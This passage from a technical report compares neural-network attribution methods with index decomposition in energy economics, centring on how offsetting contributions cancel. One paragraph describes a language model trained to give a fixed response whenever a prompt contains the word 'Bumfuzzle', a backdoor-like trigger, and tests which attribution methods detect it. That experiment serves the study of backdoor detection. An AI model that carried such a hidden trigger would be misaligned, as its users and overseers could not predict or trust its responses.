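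|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

In the hand-built network, a cancelling input switches off a hidden unit and makes its gradient zero, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give both inputs in the pair a score of zero. Both methods did much better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely. The hand-built network may therefore exaggerate how badly gradient methods do in practice. However, the trained networks did not reproduce the intended behaviour exactly, which makes the scores on those networks harder to judge.

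The scores treated as correct also depend on the order in which inputs are removed. Lee and colleagues removed the cancelling input first and its partner second. If the partner would have added 1 by itself, this order gives the partner +1 and the cancelling input −1. The Shapley value averages both orders and gives +0.5 and −0.5, so even exact Shapley values would have a quarter of the squared error of a method that scored both inputs zero. The measured fraction was about a third.

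KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but its error was more than eight times that of Shapley value sampling on both kinds of network. Lee and colleagues blame the linear model it fits, but an exact fit would recover the Shapley values, so the more likely cause is that it used too few samples. The axioms apply to exact Shapley values, and an estimate can be far from those.

Lee and colleagues also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", much like a backdoor. They measured the share of attribution that went to that word, using a metric that penalised large offsetting scores on other words. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, simple ablation scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Integrated Gradients scored poorly despite satisfying the axioms, probably because it passes through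 points between a blank and a word that correspond to no real text.

### Impossibility results and replies

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that when a network's output depends on only one input, completeness and null player force that input's score to equal the output minus the baseline output. Two such networks could both go from an output of 0 to an output of 1 as the input goes from its baseline of 0 to 1. The first output rises steadily, while the second climbs to 3 halfway and is falling by the end. Both inputs score 1, but a slight further increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second.

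*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. One such question is whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that misleading models exist, but not that training tends to produce them. An analyst who knows that a model is close to linear can rely more on its scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any method with completeness, null player and linearity gives

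contributions = gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder can't exceed a limit proportional to the number of inputs and the model's greatest curvature. All such methods therefore give nearly the same scores in a nearly linear model. The limit is of little use for large networks, because they have many inputs and their slope changes abruptly wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

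Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and null player are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. In one version of their approach, an input's score is the average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. For the output a − b with both inputs at 1 and a range of 0 to 1, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5, so the offset stays visible. But without the null player axiom, an input can get a large score without affecting the output. If the output is always 3, for example, both inputs score 3.

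Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that analysts decide exactly what they want to know, then test it by running the model repeatedly. Raskutti and colleagues similarly argue that analysts should decide what "irrelevant" means for their purpose, then choose a method that measures it.

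## Is the cancellation in the network or in the way it is divided?

The axioms of attribution constrain how a method scores a given set of components, but the analyst chooses the components, and that choice alone can create cancellation. An analyst can write any contribution c as the sum of c + M and −M without breaking completeness. Splitting 2 into +102 and −100, for example, raises the cancellation ratio from 1 to 101, and the ratio grows without limit as M increases. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, noted that a good decomposition needs criteria besides completeness, and gave the ratio of positive to negative scores as an example.

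A cancellation ratio therefore means something only for a fixed division of the network.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

An actual network can also contain this kind of split. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) studied which changes to a small network's weights leave its output the same on every input. One such change replaces a neuron with two copies whose outgoing weights sum to the original weight. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 could become two neurons with outgoing weights of 102 and −100.

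Such duplicates are extremely rare among the possible weights of the networks in that study, which have one hidden layer. In almost every other case, the only changes that preserve the output are swapping neurons and reversing the sign of all of a neuron's weights. Neither affects any neuron's contribution, so the gross contribution is fixed for a given number of neurons. However, trained weights aren't random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour networks with redundant neurons.

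Neurons are a natural division because the activation function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no equivalent natural division. Suppose two of its coordinates are 3 and 1, and the score rises by 1 per unit of the first and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The contributions are +3 and −1, and the cancellation ratio is 2. If the analyst rotates the axes so that one points along the stream's current state, that axis contributes 2 and the other contributes 0. The ratio falls to 1, although the model has not changed.

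*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) provides evidence that some of a transformer's internal axes are arbitrary in this way. Models trained from different random seeds computed in unrelated sets of axes, even though their outputs largely agreed. Researchers could also choose the axes before training without making the model worse.

Learned features don't provide a unique division either. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features from a larger autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest choosing the autoencoder's size to suit the task, but that choice could also change how much cancellation an analyst finds.

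### Complete Path Contribution

Liu and colleagues divide a network along its own connections. In their method, Complete Path Contribution, a path runs from one input to the output through one neuron in each layer. Its contribution is

path contribution = (input − baseline) × average of (slope of first connection × … × slope of last connection)

Each slope is how fast one neuron's activation changes with the activation of the neuron before it. The average is over points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, as in Integrated Gradients.

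By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is the sum of these products over every path from that input to the output. The contributions of all paths therefore sum to the change in the output. Every path passes through exactly one neuron in each layer, so grouping the paths by neuron within a layer counts each path once. A neuron's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the paths through it, and the contributions of all neurons in a layer sum to the change in the output. Energy economists call a similar property consistency in aggregation.

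The amount of cancellation still depends on the units, but an analyst can now compare it between levels because the net contribution stays the same.

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) had already used the path formula on an LSTM, a type of language model that preceded transformers. Liu and colleagues added the proof that the levels are consistent, measurements of cancellation at each level, and an exact search for the strongest paths.

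The search is necessary because a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths. For each partial path, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins with it. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit. When a complete path's exact contribution exceeds every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. The search found the 100,000 strongest paths in that network in 11 minutes on a laptop. These paths give only part of the gross contribution, because the many weaker paths could add up to a large total.

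### A worked example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes d = a + b − ab. Each input reaches d both directly and through a neuron c, which supplies the product ab. The table shows the contributions relative to a baseline of zero, then their values when a = 1 and b = 2. The last two columns show the effect of patching one path to the baseline while the others stay intact, and of restoring one path while the others stay at the baseline.

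| Path | Contribution | Value | Patch one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | b | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | a + b − ab | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The two paths from a contribute +1 and −1, so a's total is 0, but setting a to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2. Scoring only the inputs gives 0 for a and 1 for b, with a cancellation ratio of 1. Scoring the paths gives a gross contribution of 5 and a ratio of 5.

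Only the path contributions sum to the output of 1. Patching one path at a time counts the product twice, and restoring one at a time leaves it out. In this network, each path's contribution equals its Shapley value, but that isn't true of networks in general.

### An active neuron with almost no net contribution

Liu and colleagues then trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They looked for a "silent" neuron and chose neuron 13 in the first hidden layer, which is often active on images of a 3 but adds almost nothing to the logit for 3. This neuron connects to that logit through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths, whose positive and negative contributions were each substantial but almost cancelled. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for the logits of 8 and 9, where the neuron's net contribution was large.

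These figures are averages over 1,012 images of a 3, and the neuron was active on only 561 of them. Contributions can cancel in an average without cancelling on any single image. This happens, for example, if one path contributes +1 only on the first image and another contributes −1 only on the second.

Liu and colleagues examined every neuron in the first hidden layer, for each combination of digit shown and logit measured, to see how common cancellation was. They divided each neuron's contribution among its 128 edges (its connections to the next layer), and then among its 16,384 paths. The cancellation ratio was about three times as large for paths as for edges. Networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly identical results.

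Dividing the network more finely can never lower the ratio, and chance could explain how much it rose. Splitting an edge into n paths with random signs multiplies the gross figure by roughly √n, so nine active paths per edge would roughly triple it. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with random signs. Their result shows that edge scores hide a lot of cancellation, but it doesn't show that training organised the paths to oppose each other.

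### Larger image classifiers and the retina

In ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, cancellation depends on whether the analyst scores positions or channels. A channel applies the same filter at every position in the image, and its score is usually a sum over positions. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) summed the positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also tended to have large negative totals, so the usual sum hid much of their contribution. This correlation weakened in later layers.

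Liu and colleagues also tested a vision transformer. They picked two layers and sorted the paths by whether they went through an attention head in each layer or bypassed the heads through the residual stream. Paths through a head in both layers made a small net contribution because their positive and negative totals were similar in size. With layers 1 and 5, this was true for all four kinds of object they tested.

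The location of the offset depended on which two layers were chosen. With layers 1 and 5, or 5 and 10, it appeared among paths through heads in both layers. With layers 1 and 10, it appeared among paths that bypassed the heads in layer 1 but went through a head in layer 10. In that case, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both layers. An analyst who looked at only one pair of layers could therefore misjudge where the model's opposing parts are.

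The retina results come from a small network trained to predict how 36 cells in a mouse retina respond to natural films. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, which gives 256 paths to each cell. The cancellation ratio ranged from 2.7 to 12.8 across cells, with a median of 6.2. In the cell that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest negative paths went through the same second-layer channels as the strongest positive ones. The negative paths became active just as the positive ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's response.

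A second model trained from another random seed gave a ratio of 3.1 for that cell, compared with 3.0 in the first, so the offset is less likely to be an accident of one set of weights. But this result is about a model of the retina, and the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was only 0.42, or 0.60 after allowing for noise in the recordings.

### Limits of scale

Liu and colleagues did not test a language model. In GPT-2 small, just storing the slopes between one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes, unless the program recalculated them as needed. The search also has no guaranteed limit on its running time, and its upper bounds are less precise for larger units such as attention heads.

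Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace routes through language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To make this manageable, they fix the model's internal selections, such as where its heads attend, at the values they take on one input. An analyst could calculate a cancellation ratio for the resulting linear graph, but it would leave out cases where one component opposes another by changing those selections, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small.

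### The baseline can change the sign

Even with fixed units, the choice of baseline can turn a positive contribution into a negative one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 on an image, 0 on a black baseline and 0.5 on a grey one, and the output rises with the activation. The neuron's contribution is positive when measured from black and negative when measured from grey.

Liu and colleagues saw this in the digit network when they replaced the black baseline with a grey image or the average of all images. On a few images, almost every path from neuron 13 changed sign, and each time the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two baselines. But when they averaged over all the images of a 3, none of the 1,000 strongest paths changed sign. The gross contribution hardly changed either, but the net contribution shifted slightly. When contributions nearly cancel, a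 slight shift in the net can greatly change the ratio of gross to net. With a gross contribution of 1.0, for example, moving the net from 0.05 to 0.10 halves the ratio from 20 to 10.

The route from baseline to input also affects the attributions. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an output equal to (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs going from 0 to 1. Along a straight line the output stays at zero, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both inputs. If one input rises before the other, the first gets +1 and the second gets −1. Cai and colleagues recommend averaging over several routes to reveal such effects, but averaging the two possible orders gives zero again, so an analyst would have to look at each route separately.

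### The output measure can change the sign too

Cai and colleagues also prove that a feature can raise the logit of the target answer while lowering its probability. They call such a feature a weak positive contributor. It meets the condition

1 < exp(effect on target's logit) < average of exp(effect on rival's logit)

where the average gives more weight to the more probable rivals. Suppose there are two possible answers with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.50. A feature then adds 0.1 to the target's logit and 1.0 to its rival's. The target's probability falls to 0.29. The feature's contribution is +0.1 if the score is the target's logit, −0.9 if it is the logit difference, and −0.21 if it is the probability.

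With more than two answers, a feature's contribution to the target's lead depends on which rival the target is compared with. If the feature raises the target's logit by 0.1 and lowers a third answer's logit by 1.0, it contributes +1.1 to the target's lead over that answer. An auditor who calls a component "opposing" should therefore specify which score it lowers.

A feature with a negative score can still be evidence for the target. Cai and colleagues removed the 90 per cent of pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores from images of digits, then retrained the classifier on what was left. It reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.6 per cent when they removed pixels at random, so the lowest-scoring pixels carried a lot of information about the digit. One reason is that digits share strokes. Part of a 7 looks like a 1, so it can count against "7" even though it belongs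 to the 7.

### Separate interventions and silent inputs

Two contributions oppose each other in the network, and not just in the way it is divided, if changing one of them by itself has the predicted effect. Observing the model on ordinary inputs may not show this. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that activation statistics from natural prompts don't, in general, determine what an edit would do. Suppose two activations are always equal on natural prompts. A network that outputs 102 times the first minus 100 times the second then gives the same results on those prompts as one that outputs twice the first. Changing one activation while leaving the other alone distinguishes the two networks.

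Liu and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on neuron 13 in the digit network. They took all of its paths with positive average contributions and patched them to the baseline, then did the same for the paths with negative average contributions. Across the 100 combinations of digit and logit, the output changed by nearly the predicted amounts. The neuron's positive and negative paths therefore have real and opposite effects, at least on average over many images.

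An auditor could not determine from this test alone whether the offset could ever fail. The duplicated neurons with weights of 102 and −100 would pass it, because removing either one greatly changes the output. But the two copies always have the same activation, so they offset each other to the same degree on every input. An auditor also needs to look for inputs on which one side is inactive, for example by calculating a class's attributions on images from other classes. Hesse and colleagues do this, but they caution that noise can produce negative scores too.

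The LSTM that Lu and colleagues studied passes both tests. The model had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences like "the boys behind the tree run". One main path carries the subject's number to the verb, and a matching path carries the number of the noun between them. The second path is inactive when there is no such noun. In sentences with this structure, the second noun lowered the correct verb's score 77 to 94 per cent of the time when the two nouns differed in number, and usually raised it when they had the same number. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the same opposition in BERT, an early transformer.

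The researchers then disabled the second noun's path in the LSTM by replacing its activations with their averages. Accuracy rose from 74 to 94 per cent for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, and from 80 to 92 per cent for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Accuracy fell from 97 to 91 per cent when both nouns were plural, where the path had been helping.

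## How did energy economists remove the residual?

Economic growth and better efficiency push a country's energy use in opposite directions. According to Ang and Zhang's *A survey of index decomposition analysis in energy and environmental studies*, analysts began to separate such effects in the late 1970s to study how changes in the mix of products affected industry's demand for energy. Many early methods left a residual.

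Analysts start from an identity, which Boyd and Roop (2004), in *A Note on the Fisher Ideal Index Decomposition for Structural Change*, apply to a whole economy or to one industry:

energy use = sum over sectors of (activity × intensity)

Activity is how much a sector does, measured for example in dollars of output, passenger miles or floor space. Intensity is the energy the sector uses per unit of activity. The analyst has both figures for two dates and wants to know how much of the change in energy use came from each.

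If activity in a country with a single sector rises from 100 to 150 while intensity falls from 2 to 1, energy use falls from 200 to 150. The two effects are simple to express as ratios. Activity multiplied energy use by 1.5 and intensity multiplied it by 0.5, so together they multiplied it by 0.75. It is harder to express the effects as amounts of energy that add up to the change of −50, or to combine several sectors.

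### The Laspeyres residual

The Laspeyres method changes one factor at a time and holds the other at its starting value:

- activity effect = change in activity × starting intensity = 50 × 2 = +100
- intensity effect = starting activity × change in intensity = 100 × (−1) = −100

The two effects sum to zero, but energy use fell by 50, so the residual is the entire change. Multiplying out the identity shows where it comes from:

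change in energy use = activity effect + intensity effect + (change in activity × change in intensity)

The last term, 50 × (−1) = −50, is the saving on the 50 extra units of activity, each of which needs one less unit of energy than it would have at the start. It is an interaction because it is nonzero only when both factors change.

A related method, named after Hermann Paasche, holds the other factor at its final value instead. It gives +50 for activity and −150 for intensity, which leaves a residual of +50.

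Alam and Butt (2001), in *Assessing Energy Consumption and Energy Intensity Changes in Pakistan*, write that most earlier studies omitted the residual, which could cause a large error. Others reported it as an interaction and left readers to work out what it meant. Boyd and Roop add that the residual was sometimes larger than the part of the change that a study had explained, in which case the exercise might have little meaning.

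### Splitting the residual equally

In 1998, the energy economist J. W. Sun proposed dividing the interaction equally between the factors that create it. In the example, each factor takes half of −50:

- activity effect = 100 − 25 = +75
- intensity effect = −100 − 25 = −125

This is the same as multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's starting and final values. Average intensity is 1.5, so the change in activity contributes 50 × 1.5 = 75. Average activity is 125, so the change in intensity contributes 125 × (−1) = −125.

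Halving the Paasche residual of +50 also turns +50 and −150 into +75 and −125. Sun and Ang (2000) showed in *Some properties of an exact energy decomposition model* that refined versions of the Laspeyres method, the Paasche method and a third traditional method all give the same result. The Shapley value gives it too, because activity adds 100 if it changes first and 50 if it changes second, which averages to 75.

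With three factors, Sun's method gives each factor half of every two-way interaction it is part of and a third of the three-way interaction. Alam and Butt used the method to study Pakistan between 1960 and 1998, when energy use per million rupees of output rose by 3.91 tonnes of oil equivalent. Shifts in output between sectors added 9.42 tonnes, and changes in intensity within sectors removed 5.51. The cancellation ratio is 3.8, so the net rise was much smaller than the changes that produced it.

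### Logarithms and the logarithmic mean

The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI) takes a different route. Taking logarithms turns the product of activity and intensity into a sum:

ln(final energy ÷ starting energy) = ln(final activity ÷ starting activity) + ln(final intensity ÷ starting intensity)

In the example, this is −0.288 = 0.405 − 0.693. Nothing is left over, but the terms are in logarithms and the analyst wants units of energy. The solution is to multiply both sides by whatever number turns the left-hand side into the actual change:

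L = (final energy − starting energy) ÷ ln(final energy ÷ starting energy) = −50 ÷ −0.288 = 173.8

L is the logarithmic mean of the starting and final energy use. It always lies between the two, and if they are equal, L is defined as their common value. The effects are then

- activity effect = 173.8 × 0.405 = +70.5
- intensity effect = 173.8 × (−0.693) = −120.5

Each additional factor adds another logarithm, and L stays the same. With more sectors, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds up the results. This version is called additive LMDI-I.

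Gale Boyd and colleagues introduced an earlier Divisia method in 1987 that used ordinary averages instead of logarithmic means. The ordinary average of 200 and 150 is 175, which would give contributions of +71.0 and −121.3 and leave a residual of +0.3. B. W. Ang and colleagues removed that residual in the late 1990s by using the logarithmic mean instead.

The next table adds a case where intensity falls only to 4/3, so energy use stays at 200. Each cell gives the activity effect, the intensity effect and the residual.

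| Method | Energy falls from 200 to 150 | Energy stays at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | +100, −100, −50 | +100, −66.7, −33.3 |
| Paasche | +50, −150, +50 | +66.7, −100, +33.3 |
| Sun | +75, −125, 0 | +83.3, −83.3, 0 |
| Additive LMDI-I | +70.5, −120.5, 0 | +81.1, −81.1, 0 |

Sun's method and LMDI both show the offset even when the total does not change. Their results for its size differ slightly because the example involves large changes. If activity rose by only 5 per cent and intensity fell by 5 per cent, the results would differ by about 0.004.

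### Old methods under new names

Nearly all of these methods already existed in another branch of economics. de Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, trace them to index number theory, which divides a change in spending between prices and quantities. Energy intensity corresponds to price, and activity to quantity.

In 1871, Étienne Laspeyres measured inflation between two dates by comparing what the basket of goods people bought at the first date cost at each. Paasche used the basket from the second date in 1874. T. L. Bennet averaged the two approaches in 1920 and arrived at the formula that Sun proposed for energy in 1998. J. K. Montgomery published the additive LMDI-I formula in 1929.

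Other economists worked on the multiplicative form of the problem, which splits a ratio, such as 150 ÷ 200, into factors. Irving Fisher's "ideal" index of 1922 is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices. Irving Siegel extended it to any number of factors in 1945, using the same weights that Shapley derived independently in 1953.

Energy researchers reached these formulas less directly. In 2002, a group led by Johan Albrecht used the Shapley value to decompose carbon emissions without a residual, and a year later Ang and colleagues proved that this was equivalent to Sun's method. Ang and F. L. Liu introduced the name LMDI-I in 2001. Their derivation was complicated, and in 2003 the index theorist Bert Balk published a much simpler one. Boyd and Roop then drew directly on index theory and recommended Fisher's index to energy analysts.

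The older literature also offered something that a single zero-residual requirement could not, which was a set of tests for choosing among methods.

### Tests for a decomposition

**Time reversal** requires that swapping the two dates changes only the signs of the effects. The Laspeyres method fails this test because it gives +100 for activity and −100 for intensity forwards, but −50 and +150 backwards. Sun's method passes, with +75 and −125 forwards and −75 and +125 backwards.

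**Factor reversal** requires that the same formula, with the factors' roles swapped, gives every factor's effect, and that the effects sum to the whole change. De Boer and Rodrigues call a method that meets this requirement "ideal". Factor reversal is slightly stricter than perfect decomposition, the energy economists' name for completeness, although Boyd and Roop treat the two as equivalent. For example, an analyst could use the Laspeyres formula for activity (+100) and the Paasche formula for intensity (−150). These effects sum to the whole change of −50 and leave no residual, but the method fails factor reversal because it uses a different formula for each factor.

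**Proportionality** applies to multiplicative methods. If activity grows by 50 per cent in every sector, the activity index must be 1.5. Multiplicative LMDI-I gives slightly less because its weights add up to less than 1. In the Dutch data that de Boer and Rodrigues analysed, economic growth should have multiplied every sector's emissions by 1.020135, but the method gave 1.020098 on average.

**Consistency in aggregation** requires the same answer whether the analyst combines all sectors at once or first groups them and then combines the groups.

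The other tests concern data with zeros or values that change sign. All six methods in the table pass time reversal, are ideal for the total, and can handle zeros in practice, though the LMDI methods need an adjustment to do so. Additive methods divide a difference, so proportionality does not apply to them.

| Method | Name in index theory | Proportionality | Consistent in aggregation | Handles changes of sign |
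|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun (additive) | Bennet | – | Yes | Yes |
| Additive LMDI-I | Montgomery | – | Yes | No |
| Additive LMDI-II | None | – | No | No |
| Generalised Fisher (multiplicative) | Fisher | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multiplicative LMDI-I | Montgomery–Vartia | No | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative LMDI-II | Sato–Vartia | Yes | No | No |

None of the multiplicative methods passes both proportionality and consistency in aggregation, so an analyst who works with ratios has to give up one of these properties. Among the additive methods, Sun's passes every test that applies.

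De Boer and Rodrigues also consider monotonicity, which requires, for example, that the activity effect never falls when final activity rises. All the logarithmic methods can violate it, although De Boer and Rodrigues cite Balk's view that this is unlikely to matter in practice.

### Complete for the industry, incomplete for its sectors

Additive LMDI-II shows why a zero residual for the total is not enough. Suppose the sector in the worked example is steel and the industry also includes paper. Paper's activity rises from 100 to 200 while its intensity stays at 1, so its energy use also rises from 100 to 200. The industry's total energy use rises from 300 to 350.

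Additive LMDI-I weights each sector by the logarithmic mean of its own energy use. LMDI-II instead uses the sector's share of the total:

weight = L of total energy × (L of the sector's share ÷ sum of L for all sectors' shares)

This gives a weight of 178.2 instead of 173.8 for steel, and 146.1 instead of 144.3 for paper. The table shows each sector's activity and intensity effects.

| | Actual change | LMDI-I effects | LMDI-II effects | LMDI-II residual |
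|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | −50 | +70.47, −120.47 | +72.27, −123.55 | +1.28 |
| Paper | +100 | +100, 0 | +101.28, 0 | −1.28 |
| Industry | +50 | +170.47, −120.47 | +173.55, −123.55 | 0 |

Both methods account for the industry's change exactly, but LMDI-II leaves a residual in each of the two sectors, and these residuals cancel in the total. An analyst who checked only the total would conclude that the decomposition was complete. de Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, credits Ang, Huang and Mu with discovering this problem in 2009 and advises against LMDI-II because of it.

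The problem has become more important as data have become more detailed. Ang and Wang (2015), in *Index decomposition analysis with multidimensional and multilevel energy data*, consider data that record energy use by both region and economic sector. An analyst may want results for one region, or for one sector across all regions, as well as for the whole country. Ang and Wang argue that these intermediate results are meaningful only if the method leaves no residual in any subcategory and is consistent in aggregation. They recommend LMDI-I, which satisfies both conditions.

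LMDI-I can give different answers on coarser data even though it is consistent in aggregation. Suppose the analyst of steel and paper has only the industry's totals, with both activities measured in the same unit. Total activity rises from 200 to 350 and average intensity falls from 1.5 to 1. LMDI-I then gives +181.5 for activity and −131.5 for intensity, whereas adding up the sector results gives +170.5 and −120.5. Both pairs sum to +50. They differ because paper initially needed less energy per unit than steel, so its growing share would lower the average intensity even if neither sector became more efficient.

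### Zeros and changes of sign

LMDI uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero. Suppose a sector begins to use gas, so its gas intensity rises from 0 to 1 while its activity rises from 100 to 150. Gas use rises from 0 to 150. Sun's method attributes 25 of this increase to activity and 125 to intensity, but LMDI would have to divide by zero.

The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a tiny number, between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. Wood and Lenzen showed in *Zero-value problems of the logarithmic mean divisia index decomposition method* that this can produce significant errors. The gas example suggests that slow convergence is the reason. The activity effect has a limit of zero, but it is +2.6 when 10⁻¹⁰ replaces the zero intensity and still +1.3 with 10⁻²⁰, an error of about 1 per cent of the change. In data with many zeros, such errors could accumulate.

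Ang and Liu replied in *Handling zero values in the logarithmic mean Divisia index decomposition approach* (2007), citing several studies in which the tiny-number remedy gave converging results. An analyst can also use the limit, which in the gas example assigns 0 to activity and +150 to intensity. De Boer and Rodrigues consider LMDI robust to zeros in practice. However, its results in the gas example differ considerably from Sun's +25 and +125, so the choice of method matters more for a factor that starts at zero than for one that changes slightly.

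Changes of sign are a more serious obstacle for LMDI. Suppose a factory starts to sell more electricity than it buys, so its net electricity intensity goes from 2 to −1 while its activity rises from 100 to 150. Net use goes from 200 to −150. Sun's method gives +25 for activity and −375 for intensity, which sum to the change of −350. LMDI fails because it uses the logarithm of −150 ÷ 200, which is not a real number. LMDI does work if net use is negative at both dates, because the ratio is then positive.

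Chung and Rhee (2001) raised this objection in *A residual-free decomposition of the sources of carbon dioxide emissions*, a study of Korean industries. In their data, final demand for the sector covering petroleum, coal and town gas was negative at the first date and positive at the second. They proposed a different set of weights, the mean rate-of-change index, which leaves no residual even when the data contain negative values. They also argued that their results were more plausible than those of other methods.

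Ang and colleagues accepted that LMDI had this weakness, and in 2004 Ang advised analysts with negative values to choose another method. In 2007, Ang and Liu presented a solution in *Negative-value problems of the logarithmic mean Divisia index decomposition approach*. They combined their own procedure for zeros with the approach from Wu and colleagues' study of China's emissions, in which exports and changes in stocks could be negative. They concluded that LMDI could now handle any decomposition.

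This procedure may work, but De Boer and Rodrigues consider it too cumbersome to recommend because the analyst has to apply it separately to every change of sign. When they applied LMDI to Dutch data in which changes in stocks had different signs at the two dates, they first spread those changes over other categories of demand.

For additive decompositions, they recommend Sun's method if the data contain sign changes that the analyst cannot remove. Otherwise they prefer LMDI-I, because it is easier to program. With five factors, Sun's method needs 16 combinations of starting and final values for each factor. Every additional factor doubles that number, so with 20 factors it would need 524,288. LMDI-I needs only one logarithmic mean per sector, however many factors there are.

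For multiplicative decompositions, they recommend Fisher's index if values change sign, LMDI-I if the analyst needs consistency in aggregation, and LMDI-II otherwise. The choice made little difference to their own results for Dutch carbon emissions, but they studied the change from 2004 to 2005, and methods tend to agree when changes are small.

### Is a zero residual a sign of quality?

*Putting decomposition of energy use and pollution on a firm footing* (Muller, 2006) argued that leaving no residual was no reason for economists to choose a method. Activity and intensity change continuously, and each small increase in activity adds energy use at the intensity of that moment. The exact activity effect is the sum of these additions. Analysts usually have data for only two dates, so every method requires a guess about what happened in between.

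In the worked example, if activity finished growing before intensity began to fall, the exact effects would be +100 and −150. If intensity fell first, they would be +50 and −100. Both pairs sum to −50, so the analyst can't tell from the sum which is right.

Muller considers it highly unlikely that a method with no residual has guessed the whole path correctly. More plausibly, the method assigns its error to the factors, and this assignment is arbitrary unless the analyst knows more about the path. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, so a method with no residual may be less accurate than one with a small residual.

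This can happen in the worked example. Suppose activity and intensity each changed at a constant percentage rate, the path on which LMDI is exact.

| Method | Activity effect | Intensity effect | Residual | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer on this path | +70.5 | −120.5 | 0 | – |
| Divisia with ordinary averages | +71.0 | −121.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 and −0.8 |
| Sun | +75.0 | −125.0 | 0 | +4.5 and −4.5 |

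Sun's method leaves no residual, but its errors are several times larger than those of the Divisia method, which does leave one. However, this comparison depends on the path that activity and intensity followed. If both had changed in a straight line, Sun's method would be exact and LMDI would have errors of −4.5 and +4.5.

Muller suggested judging methods by the paths on which they are accurate and by how well they do in simulations where the exact answer is known. He also suggested a simple alternative to LMDI, the Divisia index with equal weights on the starting and final values. On data for carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide in Sweden and carbon dioxide in Korea, this index gave almost the same results as LMDI, and its residuals were not excessively large. But LMDI did better in the simulations when the two dates were far apart, and Muller concluded that it seemed to perform best overall.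 He therefore objected to the reason economists gave for preferring LMDI, though his own results supported the preference. The simulations apply to real economies only to the extent that activity and intensity follow similar paths there.

Boyd and Roop's results also suggest that a small residual can be harmless. They used data on US manufacturing from 1983 to 1998 to compare Fisher's index, which leaves no residual, with the Divisia index based on ordinary averages, which does leave one. In most years, the two differed only in the third significant digit or beyond. For energy other than electricity, both showed the same two effects partly offsetting each other. By 1988, lower intensity within industries had cut energy use per dollar of output by 25 per cent, while a shift towards energy-intensive industries had raised it by 13 per cent, leaving a net fall of 15 per cent.

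The strongest argument for perfect decomposition is that a large residual leaves much of the change unexplained. In the worked example, a Laspeyres analyst would report that activity and intensity offset each other exactly, and would then have to explain why energy use fell by a quarter. A large residual is a good reason to distrust a decomposition or to report the interaction separately. But a decomposition with no residual can still divide the change wrongly, as Muller's objection shows.

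### Offsets over time

More frequent data reduce the guesswork. Suppose the analyst in the worked example finds data from halfway through the period showing that activity had already reached 150 while intensity was still 2. Sun's method then gives +100 for activity in the first half and −150 for intensity in the second. With only the first and last dates, it gave +75 and −125.

Löfgren and Muller (2010), in *Swedish CO2 Emissions 1993–2006*, recommended using as many intermediate dates as possible and the most detailed division into sectors the data allow. They used LMDI to decompose emissions from Swedish business and industry year by year. They repeated the objection to zero residuals but still judged LMDI one of the best methods available.

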